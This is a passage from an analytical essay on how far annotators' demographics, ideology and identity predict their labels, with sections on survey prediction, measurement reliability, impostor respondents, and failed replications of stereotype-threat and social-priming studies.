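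(Hu and Collier also give 0.50 as the R² for the vote in a check on how they worded their prompts, and they don't explain why it is lower. It may be a slip, since the same table gives the toxicity data a figure that belongs to another dataset. Even 50% would be several times what demographics achieve alone.)

Hu and Collier suggest that the vote is so predictable because American politics has become polarized and voters increasingly act in line with their groups. This is plausible if "groups" means parties, but not if it means demographic groups, because the predictive power of demographics has stayed flat while that of partisanship has grown.

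*Polarized About Not By Race and Gender* (2025) reports that the gaps in voting between racial groups and between women and men have changed little in recent decades, but Americans are more polarized than ever in their attitudes about race and gender. Two white men may now disagree more about racism than their fathers did, even if white men as a group vote much as before. This suggests that annotators' beliefs about racism should predict their ratings of racist posts better than their race does, which is what Sap and colleagues found.

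Hu and Collier's predictions varied considerably in accuracy depending on the question. They used one fixed profile of each of 600 people to predict their answers to 21 further questions from the 2012 survey. The table gives a selection.

| Question | Variance explained by the profile |
| --- | --- |
| Approval of the president's handling of the economy | 66% |
| How much the president is to blame for the economy | 61% |
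| Support for government services and spending | 48% |
| How often the respondent prays | 40% |
| How important being American is to the respondent's identity | 35% |
| Whether the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights | 34% |
| Same-sex marriage | 33% |
| Adoption by gay and lesbian couples | 24% |
| Checks on the immigration status of suspects | 22% |

The profile explains two thirds of the variance in approval of the president, so it must contain more than demographics, which predict little about how people vote. It worked best on questions that amount to a verdict on the president, and about half as well on equal rights and same-sex marriage, which are closer to the value judgments annotators make. The shares of variance explained are also a little too high, because with 600 respondents, every six random variables in a profile would add about one percentage point.

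The vote is an unusual benchmark for labels because it is almost a restatement of party loyalty, and the median for the other 21 questions is only 35%.

### Why ideology predicts better than gender or age

*Out of One, Many* also reports how strongly answers to the 2016 survey were associated with each other among the 1,781 respondents with complete data, again using Cramér's V.

| Respondent's answer | Association with 2016 vote (Cramér's V) |
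| --- | --- |
| Party identification | 0.47 |
| Ideology | 0.40 |
| Feeling on seeing the flag | 0.25 |
| Age | 0.24 |
| Church attendance | 0.19 |
| Race | 0.17 |
| Education | 0.14 |
| Interest in politics | 0.12 |
| Gender | 0.09 |

The figure for age is misleading because Cramér's V rises by chance when a variable has many possible values, and ages from 18 to 90 provide 73. In a sample of this size, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.20. Age had a V of 0.18 with gender and 0.20 with race, which fits that explanation. Its real association with the vote is probably closer to 0.1, similar to those for education and gender.

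Ideology predicts attitudes better than gender or age partly because it is a summary of value judgments. People who call themselves conservative have usually already considered many questions about religion, authority, equality and offence, and the label reflects their answers. Gender and age can influence the same judgments, but only through people's experiences and the conclusions they draw from them, and the influence weakens at each step.

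Suppose gender correlates with ideology at 0.2, ideology correlates with a judgment at 0.5, and gender affects the judgment only through ideology. The correlation between gender and the judgment is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so gender explains 1% of the variance in the judgment, while ideology explains 25%. In the 2016 survey, the links between demographics and ideology were weaker still, with a V of 0.13 for gender, 0.12 for education and 0.11 for race.

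In one respect, these comparisons make ideology look more useful than it is. Nearly 23% of the 2016 respondents had no usable answer to the ideology question, which allows people to say that they haven't thought much about it. The table excludes them, along with anyone missing another answer, so it mostly describes people with formed political opinions. Annotators who report no ideology still produce labels, and a model that relies on ideology would have no basis for predicting them.

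Ideology is not always a stronger predictor than demographics. For the toxicity ratings that Hu and Collier took from Sap and colleagues, removing gender from the regression lowered R² by 1.8 percentage points, compared with only 0.5 for political leaning. Conservatives rated some kinds of post as less toxic than liberals did and others as more toxic, so these differences may have partly cancelled out.

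### Combinations, finer categories and strength of identification

Some people reasonably object that these figures understate how much identity matters. Being a woman may affect the attitudes of a young Black graduate and a retired white farmer differently, so an average over all women could hide two strong effects. It may also matter how much a person cares about belonging to a group. The category "Catholic", for example, includes both a man who ticks it because his parents baptised him and a man who goes to Mass every morning.

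The evidence on votes counts fairly strongly against the first part of this argument. Kim and Zilinsky's models used decision trees, which divide people by one trait and then divide each branch by another. A tree can learn that income matters among white voters and hardly at all among Black voters, without anyone specifying that combination. The accuracy of 63.9% therefore already includes whatever the models could learn from combinations of the five traits. The argument could still hold for traits the models didn't include, such as religion or sexuality, and for interactions between identity and the content of a text, some of which recur in labelled datasets.

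Finer categories also predict attitudes better. Pollsters and academics usually compare Americans who have a college degree with those who don't, and Zingher (2026) shows that this split understates how far education divides the electorate. In a hypothetical case, four education groups of equal size support a policy at rates of 35%, 45%, 55% and 75%. The four groups explain 8.8% of the variance in support. Merging the lower two and the upper two gives rates of 40% and 65%, which explain only 6.3%. A form that recorded only the two merged groups would therefore miss more than a quarter of the variance that the four groups explain, though even the four groups leave more than 90% of the total variance unexplained.

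The same kind of calculation limits how much strength of identification can improve prediction. If two groups of equal size differ by 0.35 standard deviations in their average ratings, group membership explains about 3% of the variance. Half the members of one group might identify with it strongly and differ from the other group by an average of 0.6 standard deviations, while the other half identify weakly and differ by only 0.1. The overall gap would still be 0.35, but group membership and strength of identification together would explain 5.8% of the variance. If the weak identifiers didn't differ from the other group at all and the strong ones differed by 0.7, the two together would explain 8.4%. Strength of identification could therefore greatly affect how identity relates to ratings and still predict individuals' ratings poorly.

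Some questions in existing data come close to measuring how strongly people identify with a group. The survey of people who annotated the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments asked how important religion was in their lives. When Hu and Collier removed that answer, R² fell by 1.3 percentage points, about three times as much as when they removed age or gender. Party identification, the best predictor of the 2016 vote in the table above, also records strength, from "strong Democrat" to "strong Republican".

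Both results fit the idea that commitment to a group predicts more than membership does, but neither tests it well. People largely choose a party because they agree with it, and the religion question doesn't ask which religion a person has. Questions about how strongly people identify with a group are also similar to attitude questions. Hu and Collier's profile explained 35% of the variance in how important being American is to a person's identity, about as much as for views on equal rights, even though the identity question appears to measure only identification.

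A better test would ask all annotators which groups they belong to and how much each membership matters to them. It would then check whether, among annotators with the same ideology, the gap between groups is larger for those who identify strongly with their group. If the gap disappeared once ideology was held constant, a developer could ask about ideology instead. Identification could still have an influence, though, because caring about a group may help shape a person's politics.

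### From a survey answer to a label

Hu and Collier point out that a survey resembles an annotation project in which more than a thousand people label a handful of sentences. Survey professionals have tested those sentences to remove ambiguity, but no one has done this for a comment from 4chan. Two annotators with identical values may rate the comment differently because one of them took it as a joke.

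This makes the low figures for labels less surprising. Suppose demographics explain 10% of the variance in a considered choice such as a vote, and half the variation among people judging the same comment is momentary noise. If identity influenced the stable half as strongly as it influences votes, it would explain about 5% of the total variation. In the seven labelled datasets with demographics only, demographics explain a median of 4% of the variation within an item. The identity form may still be crude, but these numbers alone are not evidence that it predicts annotators' judgments much less well than voters' choices.

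The survey results also help explain why language models are poor at imitating annotators from a profile. On the ANES questions, Hu and Collier's best model captured about 81% of the variance that a regression could explain, without any training on the answers. Where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, as it does for most labelled datasets, the models often captured almost nothing. Since the models can evidently use an informative profile, much of their failure with annotators comes from how little information the usual profile contains.

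The task can change how much a person's general views affect their answers. Respondents to a survey on same-sex marriage give their own opinion. An annotator may instead have to decide whether a comment meets a written definition of hate speech, and can find the comment disgusting but still conclude that it doesn't. The more precisely the instructions define the category, the less ideology can affect the labels, provided that annotators follow the instructions.

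Many published datasets leave annotators a lot of room for personal opinion. Hu and Collier's version of the toxicity task has annotators rate how toxic they "personally" find a comment, whereas their version of the irony task first defines irony and gives examples. Survey results should carry over better to the toxicity task, because surveys also ask for opinions.

Surveys could also understate the influence of identity on some labels. Sachdeva and colleagues found that annotators from several racial groups were more sensitive to comments about their own group. A general survey question about racism doesn't include an insult aimed at the respondent's group, so the answer might not reveal that sensitivity.

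Party identification is hard to use outside the country where those parties run. A developer with annotators in 21 countries can't ask them all whether they are strong Democrats, and "liberal" means different things in different places. Questions about the subject of the task, such as whether online abuse is a serious problem, are easier to ask everywhere, though translation can change their meaning.

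## How accurate and stable self-descriptions and labels are

Identity could predict labels badly simply because researchers measure both badly. Annotators may tick a box that doesn't fit them, lie to qualify for paid work, or describe themselves differently a year later. They may also label the same comment differently from one week to the next.

### Ill-fitting boxes and false answers

Fixed categories work worst for people who belong to more than one. Pew Research Center reported that only a third of Americans who ticked more than one race in the 2000 census ticked the same ones in 2010. Such changes are much rarer in the population as a whole. In the Niskanen Center's *How our politics changes our racial views and identities*, the political scientist Alexander Agadjanian puts them at about 6% of Americans between those two censuses and 8% between 2016 and 2020.

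Asking annotators to describe their identity twice won't reveal every label that fits poorly. A woman with a Korean mother and a Brazilian father might tick "Asian" every time, a reliable answer that leaves out half of her background.

False answers are most likely when pay depends on them. In four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, Chandler and Paolacci (2017, *Lie for a Dime*) found that a substantial number of workers misrepresented their demographics or the products they owned to qualify for a study. Most screening answers were honest, but when a study sought a rare group, most of the people who qualified could still be impostors. Suppose 1,000 people answer a screening question, 10 of them belong to the group, and 2% of the other 990 lie. About 98% of the answers are true, but the study gets 10 genuine members and about 20 impostors.

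Impostors also distort the group's average rating. If two thirds of the group are impostors who rate comments like everyone else, and genuine members rate them 0.6 points higher, the measured gap is only 0.2 points. Recruiting more people with the same question won't help, because the same share of them will be impostors.

Wessling, Huber and Netzer report that one of them asked for workers who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 people began the study, and all but 33 left when asked for a screenshot as proof. Some of those who left may have been eligible but thought the screenshot too much trouble. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* reports a lower rate in a paid survey about flu vaccination, where between 10% and 23% of participants misled the researchers about their eligibility.

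Online polls that anyone can join for a reward have a related problem, because some respondents click through as fast as possible. Pew Research Center found that these bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, and that errors for those groups were nearly twice as large as for the general population. In one experiment, 12% of respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Bogus respondents are hard to screen out. Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three methods, and one of them, matching people to voter records, increased the error because it removed genuine respondents.

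Removing annotators who disagree with everyone else would catch some spammers, but also members of small groups with a distinct view. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model meant to distinguish spammers from these members by estimating each annotator's competence and a separate label for each group. On artificial data, it recovered the groups' different labels and identified the spammers. With real annotators, it would depend on people reporting their group membership truthfully.

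People seem to be much more accurate when nothing depends on the answer. In early checks on Mechanical Turk, about 99% of demographic answers stayed the same over time. Annotators of the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments described themselves again with each task, and Orlikowski and colleagues noticed that some gave conflicting answers, such as two different age groups. The work took several months, so a birthday or a new degree could explain some of these conflicts. Orlikowski and colleagues couldn't tell such changes from mistakes, so they used each person's most frequent answer.

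### When politics changes the identity people report

Some people change their answer because they have come to see themselves differently. Egan (2020), in *Identity as Dependent Variable*, used a survey that followed the same Americans for four years and found that their party loyalty predicted later changes in the ethnicity and religion they reported. These changes moved them towards the typical profile of their political side. Egan points out that political scientists usually treat ethnicity, religion and sexuality as influencing politics without being influenced by it. Agadjanian and Lacy (2021), in *Changing Votes, Changing Identities?*, found that changes in racial identity were strongly related to switching votes between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections.

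Factors other than politics also influence how people describe themselves. In *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, Saperstein and Penner found from two decades of survey data that the race people report changes in response to changes in their social position. Critics have argued that such changes are less common than this work suggests, partly because interviewers may have affected the answers.

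Random mistakes usually make identity look less predictive than it is, but politically motivated changes can make it look more predictive. Imagine 1,000 annotators who were raised Christian and 1,000 who were raised without a religion. Half of each group are conservatives, who rate comments half a point lower than liberals do, and religion itself has no influence on anyone's ratings. The two groups therefore have the same average. Now 100 of the liberals stop calling themselves Christian, and 100 of the conservatives start. Christians are now 60% conservative and the others 40%, so the Christians' average is lower by

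(0.60 − 0.40) × 0.5 = 0.1 points

A regression would find that Christians rate comments lower, although religion never changed a single rating.

In this example, 10% of people switched for political reasons. Only 8% changed their racial identification for any reason between 2016 and 2020, so the false gap would probably be smaller for race, at least over a few years, and age is hardly affected.

It is also hard to show that politics came first. If someone changes both party and religion between two surveys, a marriage or a move to another town could have caused both changes. *Follow the Party* (Wang, 2023) therefore separates long-standing partisans who change their identity from people who change it along with their party. The long-standing partisans are better evidence that politics influences identity, because they held their politics before their identity changed.

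This matters a good deal for the claim that an annotator's social position shapes her judgment, but not much to a developer who only wants to predict labels, since a correlation helps with that whichever way the influence runs. Holding ideology constant would remove the false gap in the example, but also any real influence that religion has through ideology. Asking annotators which religion they grew up with would help, because their present politics can't have changed that, although it could affect how they remember it.

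### How often annotators contradict themselves

Researchers rarely check whether annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported doing so. They had people label 50 items in each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later. For offensive language, people gave the same label both times in 74.4% of cases, while two different people agreed in 68.3%. An earlier study of hate speech by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found almost the same rate of self-agreement, 74.5%.

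Only 16 people completed both rounds of the newer study. It used only items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so self-agreement is probably higher on ordinary items. But a few careless people can't explain the result, because every annotator's self-agreement rate across the four tasks was between 67.5% and 81.5%.

People seem to change their answers more because a decision is close than because they are careless. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, participants made their usual choice more than 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the case, and 86% to 88% of the time when people were divided. They were also less consistent when, by their own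 standards, the two patients had similar claims. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that they were paying attention.

Annotators may repeat their own labels much more often when they are practised and the criteria are clear. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), the main annotator relabelled 500 comments for toxicity and agreed with the earlier labels 97% to 98% of the time. Judgments of AI output have been less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference had been slight, they repeated it only 59% of the time.

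Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for contradictions in PRISM and another existing dataset. One PRISM participant scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 20% of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. They also report a rate of 56% for the typical participant. Both figures can be right only if a few people supplied a large share of the consistent pairs.

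They argue that some ratings express no preference, since few people have settled views on how good a greeting is. On other questions, people may form a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may partly explain this, because someone who rates nearly every prompt 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove lenient people as well as careless ones.

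Annotators who change a label may still accept their original one. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their reasons. When these people reviewed their own labels and explanations two months later, the typical annotator rejected only about 7%. Accepting an old label is easier than arriving at it again, though, because the annotators could see their earlier reasons.

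### Correcting for unreliable measures

An identity questionnaire can't predict the part of a label that an annotator wouldn't repeat. If she calls a comment offensive on Monday and harmless on Thursday, her gender, age and politics can't explain the change, because they were the same on both days. In classical test theory, reliability is the share of the variance that comes from people's stable answers rather than momentary error.

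For a single predictor, R² is the squared covariance of identity and labels, divided by the product of their variances. (The covariance measures how far the two vary together.) Random error doesn't change the covariance on average, but it increases the variances. If the labels have a reliability of 0.6, the error makes their variance 1/0.6 times as large as it would otherwise be, so R² falls to 0.6 of its true value. Error in the identity answers lowers it in the same way, which gives

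observed R² = true R² × reliability of labels × reliability of identity

For an observed R² of 3%, about the usual figure for demographics, and reliabilities of 0.6 for labels and 0.9 for identity,

true R² = 0.03 / (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.54 = 0.056

or about 5.6%. The corresponding gap between two equal groups rises from 0.35 to 0.49 standard deviations. Even if identity determined people's stable judgments completely, the observed R² would be only 54%.

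The corrected figure describes the link between identity and stable judgments, but it doesn't improve predictions, because a developer still has only the noisy labels and the answers on the form. Noise in the labels cancels out in group averages, but errors in group membership usually shrink the measured gap between groups, however many people take part.

### When the correction misleads

It is easy to put the wrong number into the formula. Self-agreement of 74% is not a reliability of 0.74, because people who labelled at random would also agree with themselves fairly often. If half the labels are "offensive", chance alone gives 50%, and the reliability is

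(0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48

A reliability of 0.6 would require self-agreement of 80%. The reliability estimate also depends on the time between the two rounds. Annotators who see an item twice in one session may remember their first answer, which makes the labels look more reliable than they are. After a year, some will have changed their minds, and the correction would count that as error.

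Categories also cause problems in measuring identity, because the effect of false answers depends on the size of the group. The right measure for a two-way category is the squared correlation between the true and recorded answers. If 1% of men and women tick the wrong box and the groups are equal in size, the squared correlation is 0.96. In the earlier example with 10 genuine members and 20 impostors among 1,000 people, it is only about 0.33, although 98% of the answers were correct.

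The formula also assumes that errors in identity and in labels are unrelated. Suppose a fifth of the annotators who say they are Hispanic are bogus respondents who give every comment a 1, while genuine annotators of every background average 2.5. The Hispanic average will be 2.2, and the bogus respondents account for the entire 0.3-point gap. Dividing by the reliabilities would make this false effect look even larger. It would also inflate any part of R² that arose by chance, and any gap created by people who changed their identity to match their politics.

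Finally, the reliability has to describe the same variation as the R². Suppose the labels have 100 units of variance, of which 45 lie between items, 40 are momentary noise and 15 are stable differences between people judging the same item. Over the whole dataset, 60 of the 100 units are stable, which gives the reliability of 0.6 used above. Among people judging the same item, only 15 of 55 are, a reliability of 0.27. If identity explains 3 units, then

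share of all stable variation = 3 / (60 × 0.9) = 5.6%

share of stable differences between people = 3 / (15 × 0.9) = 22%

Both figures are correct, but the second answers the question of why annotators disagree.

### How much measurement error can explain

The study by Abercrombie and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of this disagreement is stable. Two people labeling the same item for offensiveness gave different labels 31.7% of the time, and one person labeling it twice gave different labels 25.6% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, the chance that two labels differ is twice their variance, so dividing the second rate by the first gives the share of variance within an item that is noise, about 80%. The other 20% or so is stable differences between people.

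Demographics typically explain about 4% of the variation within an item. If only 20% of that variation is stable, they explain 4 / (20 × 0.9), or about 22%, of the stable disagreement. If 60% is stable, they explain about 7%. Measurement error can therefore make identity look several times less important than it is. But even at 22%, more than three quarters of the stable disagreement is among people with the same recorded identity.

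The true share is probably closer to the lower figure. The 20% estimate comes from 16 people and unusually divisive items, and some of the 4% arose by chance. Saakyan and colleagues provide evidence that needs no correction for noisy labels. They separated steady differences in harshness between raters from other variation, and demographics explained between 1% and 9% of those differences in the six datasets that allowed a fair test. Their analysis leaves out stable reactions to particular texts, where identity may matter more.

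In the first study by Sap and colleagues, annotators' racist beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts much better than their race did. Noise in the labels can't explain this difference either, because it would have weakened both predictors equally.

Crude categories remain a possible explanation, because the correction counts consistent answers as accurate. If the form's categories lose as much information as merging four education groups into two did in Zingher's example, finer categories would raise a corrected 7% to about 10%. A better form could account for most of the remaining disagreement only if identity were so complicated that the current categories lost far more information than this.

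Dataset builders could measure much of this instead of guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items. If every annotator labeled ten items again two weeks later, the builders would know how much of the disagreement identity could possibly explain.

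## Laboratory studies of identity priming and their replications

Even a perfectly reliable identity questionnaire could distort a dataset if answering it changed how people label. For example, a woman who has just ticked "Muslim" on a form may judge a comment about mosques differently than she would have before. Psychologists have studied such effects since the 1990s, mostly on test scores and small choices rather than ratings, and several of the best-known results have failed to replicate in larger experiments.

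The proposed mechanism has three steps. Asking an annotator about her identity brings her group membership to mind. This makes ideas linked to the group easier to recall, including the group's own norms or outsiders' stereotypes about it. These ideas then influence what she does next, so she gives the comment a 4 instead of a 3.

Psychologists broadly accept that one idea can make a related one easier to recall. People recognise the word "doctor" faster after seeing "nurse" than after seeing "cat". Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, distinguish this from *social priming*, the claim that a passing cue can change attitudes and behaviour. In a famous 1996 experiment, people reportedly walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age. Most of the controversy is over whether bringing an idea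 to mind can change what people do.

Researchers bring identity to mind in three main ways. They show people an incidental cue, such as a flag in the background of a photograph, ask them directly which group they belong to, or state a stereotype, for instance by telling women that a maths test measures gender differences. A demographic form asks directly, but many of the largest replications used incidental cues or stated stereotypes, so they are only indirect evidence about forms. The type of cue may well matter. *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat* (Dolan, 2019) reports on a review in which blatant cues had stronger effects than subtle ones.

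### Asking about race before a test

*Stereotype threat* is the risk of confirming a negative stereotype about one's own group. Steele and Aronson (1995) argued in *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans* that Black students who struggle with a hard test may worry about confirming a stereotype about Black people's intelligence, and that this worry distracts them from the test.

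In one of Steele and Aronson's experiments, Black and white Stanford students took a difficult 25-minute verbal test. The experimenter told them it would not evaluate their ability. Just before the test, they filled in a short form about their age, year of study, major, siblings and parents' education, and half of the forms ended with a question about race. Black students who answered that question did worse than Black students whose form left it out. Without the question, Black and white students did equally well after adjustment for their earlier SAT scores. In a follow-up with only Black students, those who had to state their race averaged 4.4 correct answers, compared with 7.7 for the others.

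This would be worrying for anyone who puts a demographic form before an annotation task, because the cue was such an ordinary question. But each group in the main experiment had only 11 people. For two groups of size n, the gap in standard deviations follows from the t statistic, which is the difference divided by its standard error:

d = t × √(2/n) = 2.43 × √(2/11) = 1.04

The 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.9 standard deviations, using the standard deviation that remains after adjusting for SAT scores. To be significant in this experiment, a difference needed a t of about 2.02, or a d of 0.86. If the true effect had been 0.2, Steele and Aronson could have found it significant only by overestimating it more than fourfold.

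Steele and Aronson's evidence for the mechanism is mixed. In the follow-up, students who had stated their race were more anxious and spent longer on the first few questions, as the theory predicts. But in the main experiment, stating their race didn't make Black students report more stereotype threat afterwards. Participants often said they had thought nothing of the question because they were asked it so frequently. Steele and Aronson suggest that the hard test may have left all the Black students feeling threatened by the time they filled in the questionnaire.

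In another experiment, Steele and Aronson made the race question optional. Only three of the 12 Black students who expected a test of their ability answered it, while everyone in the other conditions did. The numbers are tiny, but annotators may likewise be more likely to leave an ethnicity question blank if they think researchers will use their answer to judge their work.

Stricker and Ward (2004) tested the same cue in real exams by requiring some students, but not others, to state their ethnicity and gender before an Advanced Placement calculus exam or college placement tests. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, quotes their conclusion that asking had no effect on Black students, women or other groups that was both statistically and practically significant. This does not rule out small effects, and Danaher and Crandall later argued from the same data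 that moving the gender question to the end would help women. Inglis and O'Hagan (2022), in *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*, tested this idea in a British maths competition for schoolchildren and found no evidence for it.

People who believe in stereotype threat can reply that a real exam already makes Black students worry about the stereotype, so asking about ethnicity adds nothing. Steele told Stricker and Ward about an unpublished pilot study in which asking about ethnicity made no difference when he presented the test as a measure of ability. This explanation is possible, but as Replication Index points out, checking it properly would take a single experiment that varies both the ethnicity question and the description of the test.

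### Two identities in the same person

*Stereotype susceptibility* (Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady, 1999) tested the prediction that an Asian-American woman would do better on a maths test when thinking about being Asian and worse when thinking about being a woman. The prediction was based on two common American stereotypes, that Asians are good at maths and that women are bad at it.

The cues were short questionnaires. One group answered questions about their family and ethnic involvement, another about single-sex and mixed living arrangements, and a control group about unrelated matters such as how often they ate out. The 46 women then took a 12-question maths test, and the groups' accuracy followed the predicted order.

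This design has an advantage over comparing Black and white students, because scores within the same group should move in opposite directions depending on the cue, which general nervousness about personal questions can't explain. Shih and Pittinsky (2005) also report the reverse pattern on a verbal test, where the stereotypes favour women over Asians.

Two teams repeated the maths experiment under a plan registered in advance. Gibson, Losee and Vitiello (2014), in *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, tested 158 Asian women at six universities in the southeastern United States. Moon and Roeder (2014), in *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, tested 139 at Berkeley. The table shows the share of attempted questions that the women answered correctly.

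| Participants | Asian identity cue | Control | Female identity cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shih and colleagues (46) | 54% | 49% | 43% |
| Gibson and colleagues, only those aware of both stereotypes (127) | 63% | 55% | 51% |
| Moon and Roeder, everyone (139) | 46% | 50% | 43% |
| Moon and Roeder, only those aware of both stereotypes (106) | 47% | 50% | 43% |

Gibson and colleagues found no significant difference between the two identity cues among all the women they tested (d = 0.27). The difference was significant (d = 0.53) only when they excluded women who didn't know one or both of the stereotypes. They had planned this analysis beforehand, and it makes theoretical sense because a stereotype can't influence someone who has never heard of it. But most participants answered the questions about stereotypes after the test. If the cue or the test affected their answers, the women left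 in each group would no longer be comparable.

Moon and Roeder avoided this problem by asking about the stereotypes in an online survey before the laboratory session. They found no significant difference, even among women who knew both stereotypes, and the control group did best. But they also asked for demographic information in the survey, so even the control group had recently answered questions about their identity and the stereotypes.

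Neither replication is large enough to rule out a modest effect. The precision-weighted average of the two full-sample estimates is d = 0.22, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.51, so the experiments are compatible with anything from no effect to one large enough to matter.

A more direct cue may reverse the effect. *When positive stereotypes threaten intellectual performance* (Cheryan and Bodenhausen, 2000) found that Asian-American women did worse on a maths task after being asked how important their racial identity was to them. Cheryan and Bodenhausen suggest that the explicit questions made the women aware of other people's high expectations. This is plausible, but if thinking about being Asian can either raise or lower scores, the theory needs to predict which will happen.

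### Larger experiments and the reply to them

Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated a 2005 experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens in which women did worse on a maths test after being told that it measured gender differences. The original had 45 participants and an estimated effect among women of d = −0.82. In eight replications with 1,502 participants, including 822 women, the estimate was −0.006 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.14). Women scored 0.37 standard deviations lower than men overall, but the threatening instructions did not explain this gap. An earlier registered experiment with 2,064 Dutch pupils, *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* (2019), also found no overall effect on girls.

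Psychologist Mary Murphy, who has studied stereotype threat for more than 20 years, disputes the conclusion that it isn't real. In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, she distinguishes feeling threatened from scoring lower. A woman may worry about confirming a stereotype and still do well, especially on an easy test, because she wants to disprove it. According to Murphy, threat lowers scores only when the worry is active, the result has real consequences for the test-taker's future or identity, and the test is at the limit of their ability. The effect can also fade if the stereotype weakens.

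These are reasonable conditions, but the evidence doesn't fit them very well. Stricker and Ward studied exams with real consequences and found no meaningful effect. Steele and Aronson found a very large one after telling students that nobody would evaluate their ability. Murphy could answer that the race question put the students' identity at stake anyway, but then it is hard to say which situations would not meet the conditions. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the replication by Stoevenbelt and colleagues, argues that the theory now has to predict beforehand when threat should reduce performance.

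Murphy also cites a registered meta-analysis, accepted for publication, in which effects on women's maths scores have weakened over time but effects of race persist. This is probably the project that Lewis and Michalak (2019) described in *Has Stereotype Threat Dissipated Over Time?*, which set out to test whether the early evidence was weak from the start or the effect has since declined. Another registered project, Warne and Larsen's *Protocol for a meta-analysis of stereotype threat in African Americans* (2024), fits the description less well because it doesn't cover women's maths scores separately.

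The persistent average effect for race is some evidence for Murphy's view, but it may also persist because the evidence still relies heavily on small studies. Large registered experiments have pulled down the estimates for women's maths scores. Leaving unpublished results out of a meta-analysis can also inflate its estimate considerably. In *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Age-Based Stereotype Threat*, including them reduced the estimated effect on older people from 0.42 to 0.28.

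New experiments would be more informative than another average of the old ones. Alston, Darity and colleagues found no effect at a historically Black university, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a white man. Students there may feel less threatened than Black students at a mostly white university, so this result doesn't rule out an effect elsewhere. *Stereotype Threat in Black College Students Across Many Operationalizations* (Forscher, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger planned test, with about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites. The plan includes three procedures to increase threat and three to reduce it, so a single badly chosen cue could not explain a null result. Murphy is a co-author, which should make the result harder for either side to dismiss.

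### What happens when someone else repeats the experiment

Mac Giolla and colleagues collected 70 close replications of 49 published findings on social priming in general, not only stereotype threat. In these replications, researchers tried to follow the original procedure as exactly as possible. Most of the replications used incidental cues rather than identity questions. Only 12 of the 70 (17%) found a significant effect in the original direction.

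| Who ran the replication | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (d) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team including an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| Independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

The independent teams ran 52 replications, covering 35 of the 49 findings. If none of these 35 effects were real, about one replication should have been significant in the original direction by chance, with a 27% chance that none would be. The results are therefore roughly what we would expect if social priming did not exist. The independent estimates also varied no more than sampling error would predict. They should have varied more if priming worked in some settings but not others.

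Defenders of priming have argued that the effects depend on subtle features of the situation, or on skills that the original researchers have and others lack. Either could explain a few failures, but more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, and it would be strange if all of them had missed the right conditions. Mac Giolla and colleagues think it more likely that the original findings were unreliable, although their data can't show exactly why original authors succeeded so much more often. Independent teams may also have picked findings they already doubted, in which case other priming effects could be more robust than these.

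Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Priming Behavior*, a much larger review that combined 351 studies comparing the effects of incidental and neutral cues on behavior. The accepted manuscript, which counted 359 studies, put the average effect at d = 0.38. The effect was similar for cues that name an action, such as "achieve", and cues that don't, such as God or a flag. It stayed about the same after several statistical corrections for unpublished results.

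The two reviews disagree mainly because they include different studies. The original experiments in the review by Mac Giolla and colleagues had an average effect of 0.72, and a typical one had 57 participants. If half of a literature consisted of studies like these and the other half found no effect, its average would be 0.36, even if the true effect were zero. A moderate average is therefore weak evidence when researchers mostly publish successes, though this doesn't prove that Dai and colleagues' average arose that way.

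Statistical corrections help only if their assumptions are right. The usual methods assume that journals reject studies with statistically insignificant results. They work less well if researchers try several analyses and report the one that succeeds, because the estimate is then inflated even if every study is published. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) criticises Dai and colleagues on similar grounds and challenges supporters to demonstrate the effect in new experiments. That seems fair, because a registered replication doesn't require anyone to guess how many failed studies are missing. For the same reason, the independent replications deserve more weight than the larger review.

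### Flags, bankers and religion

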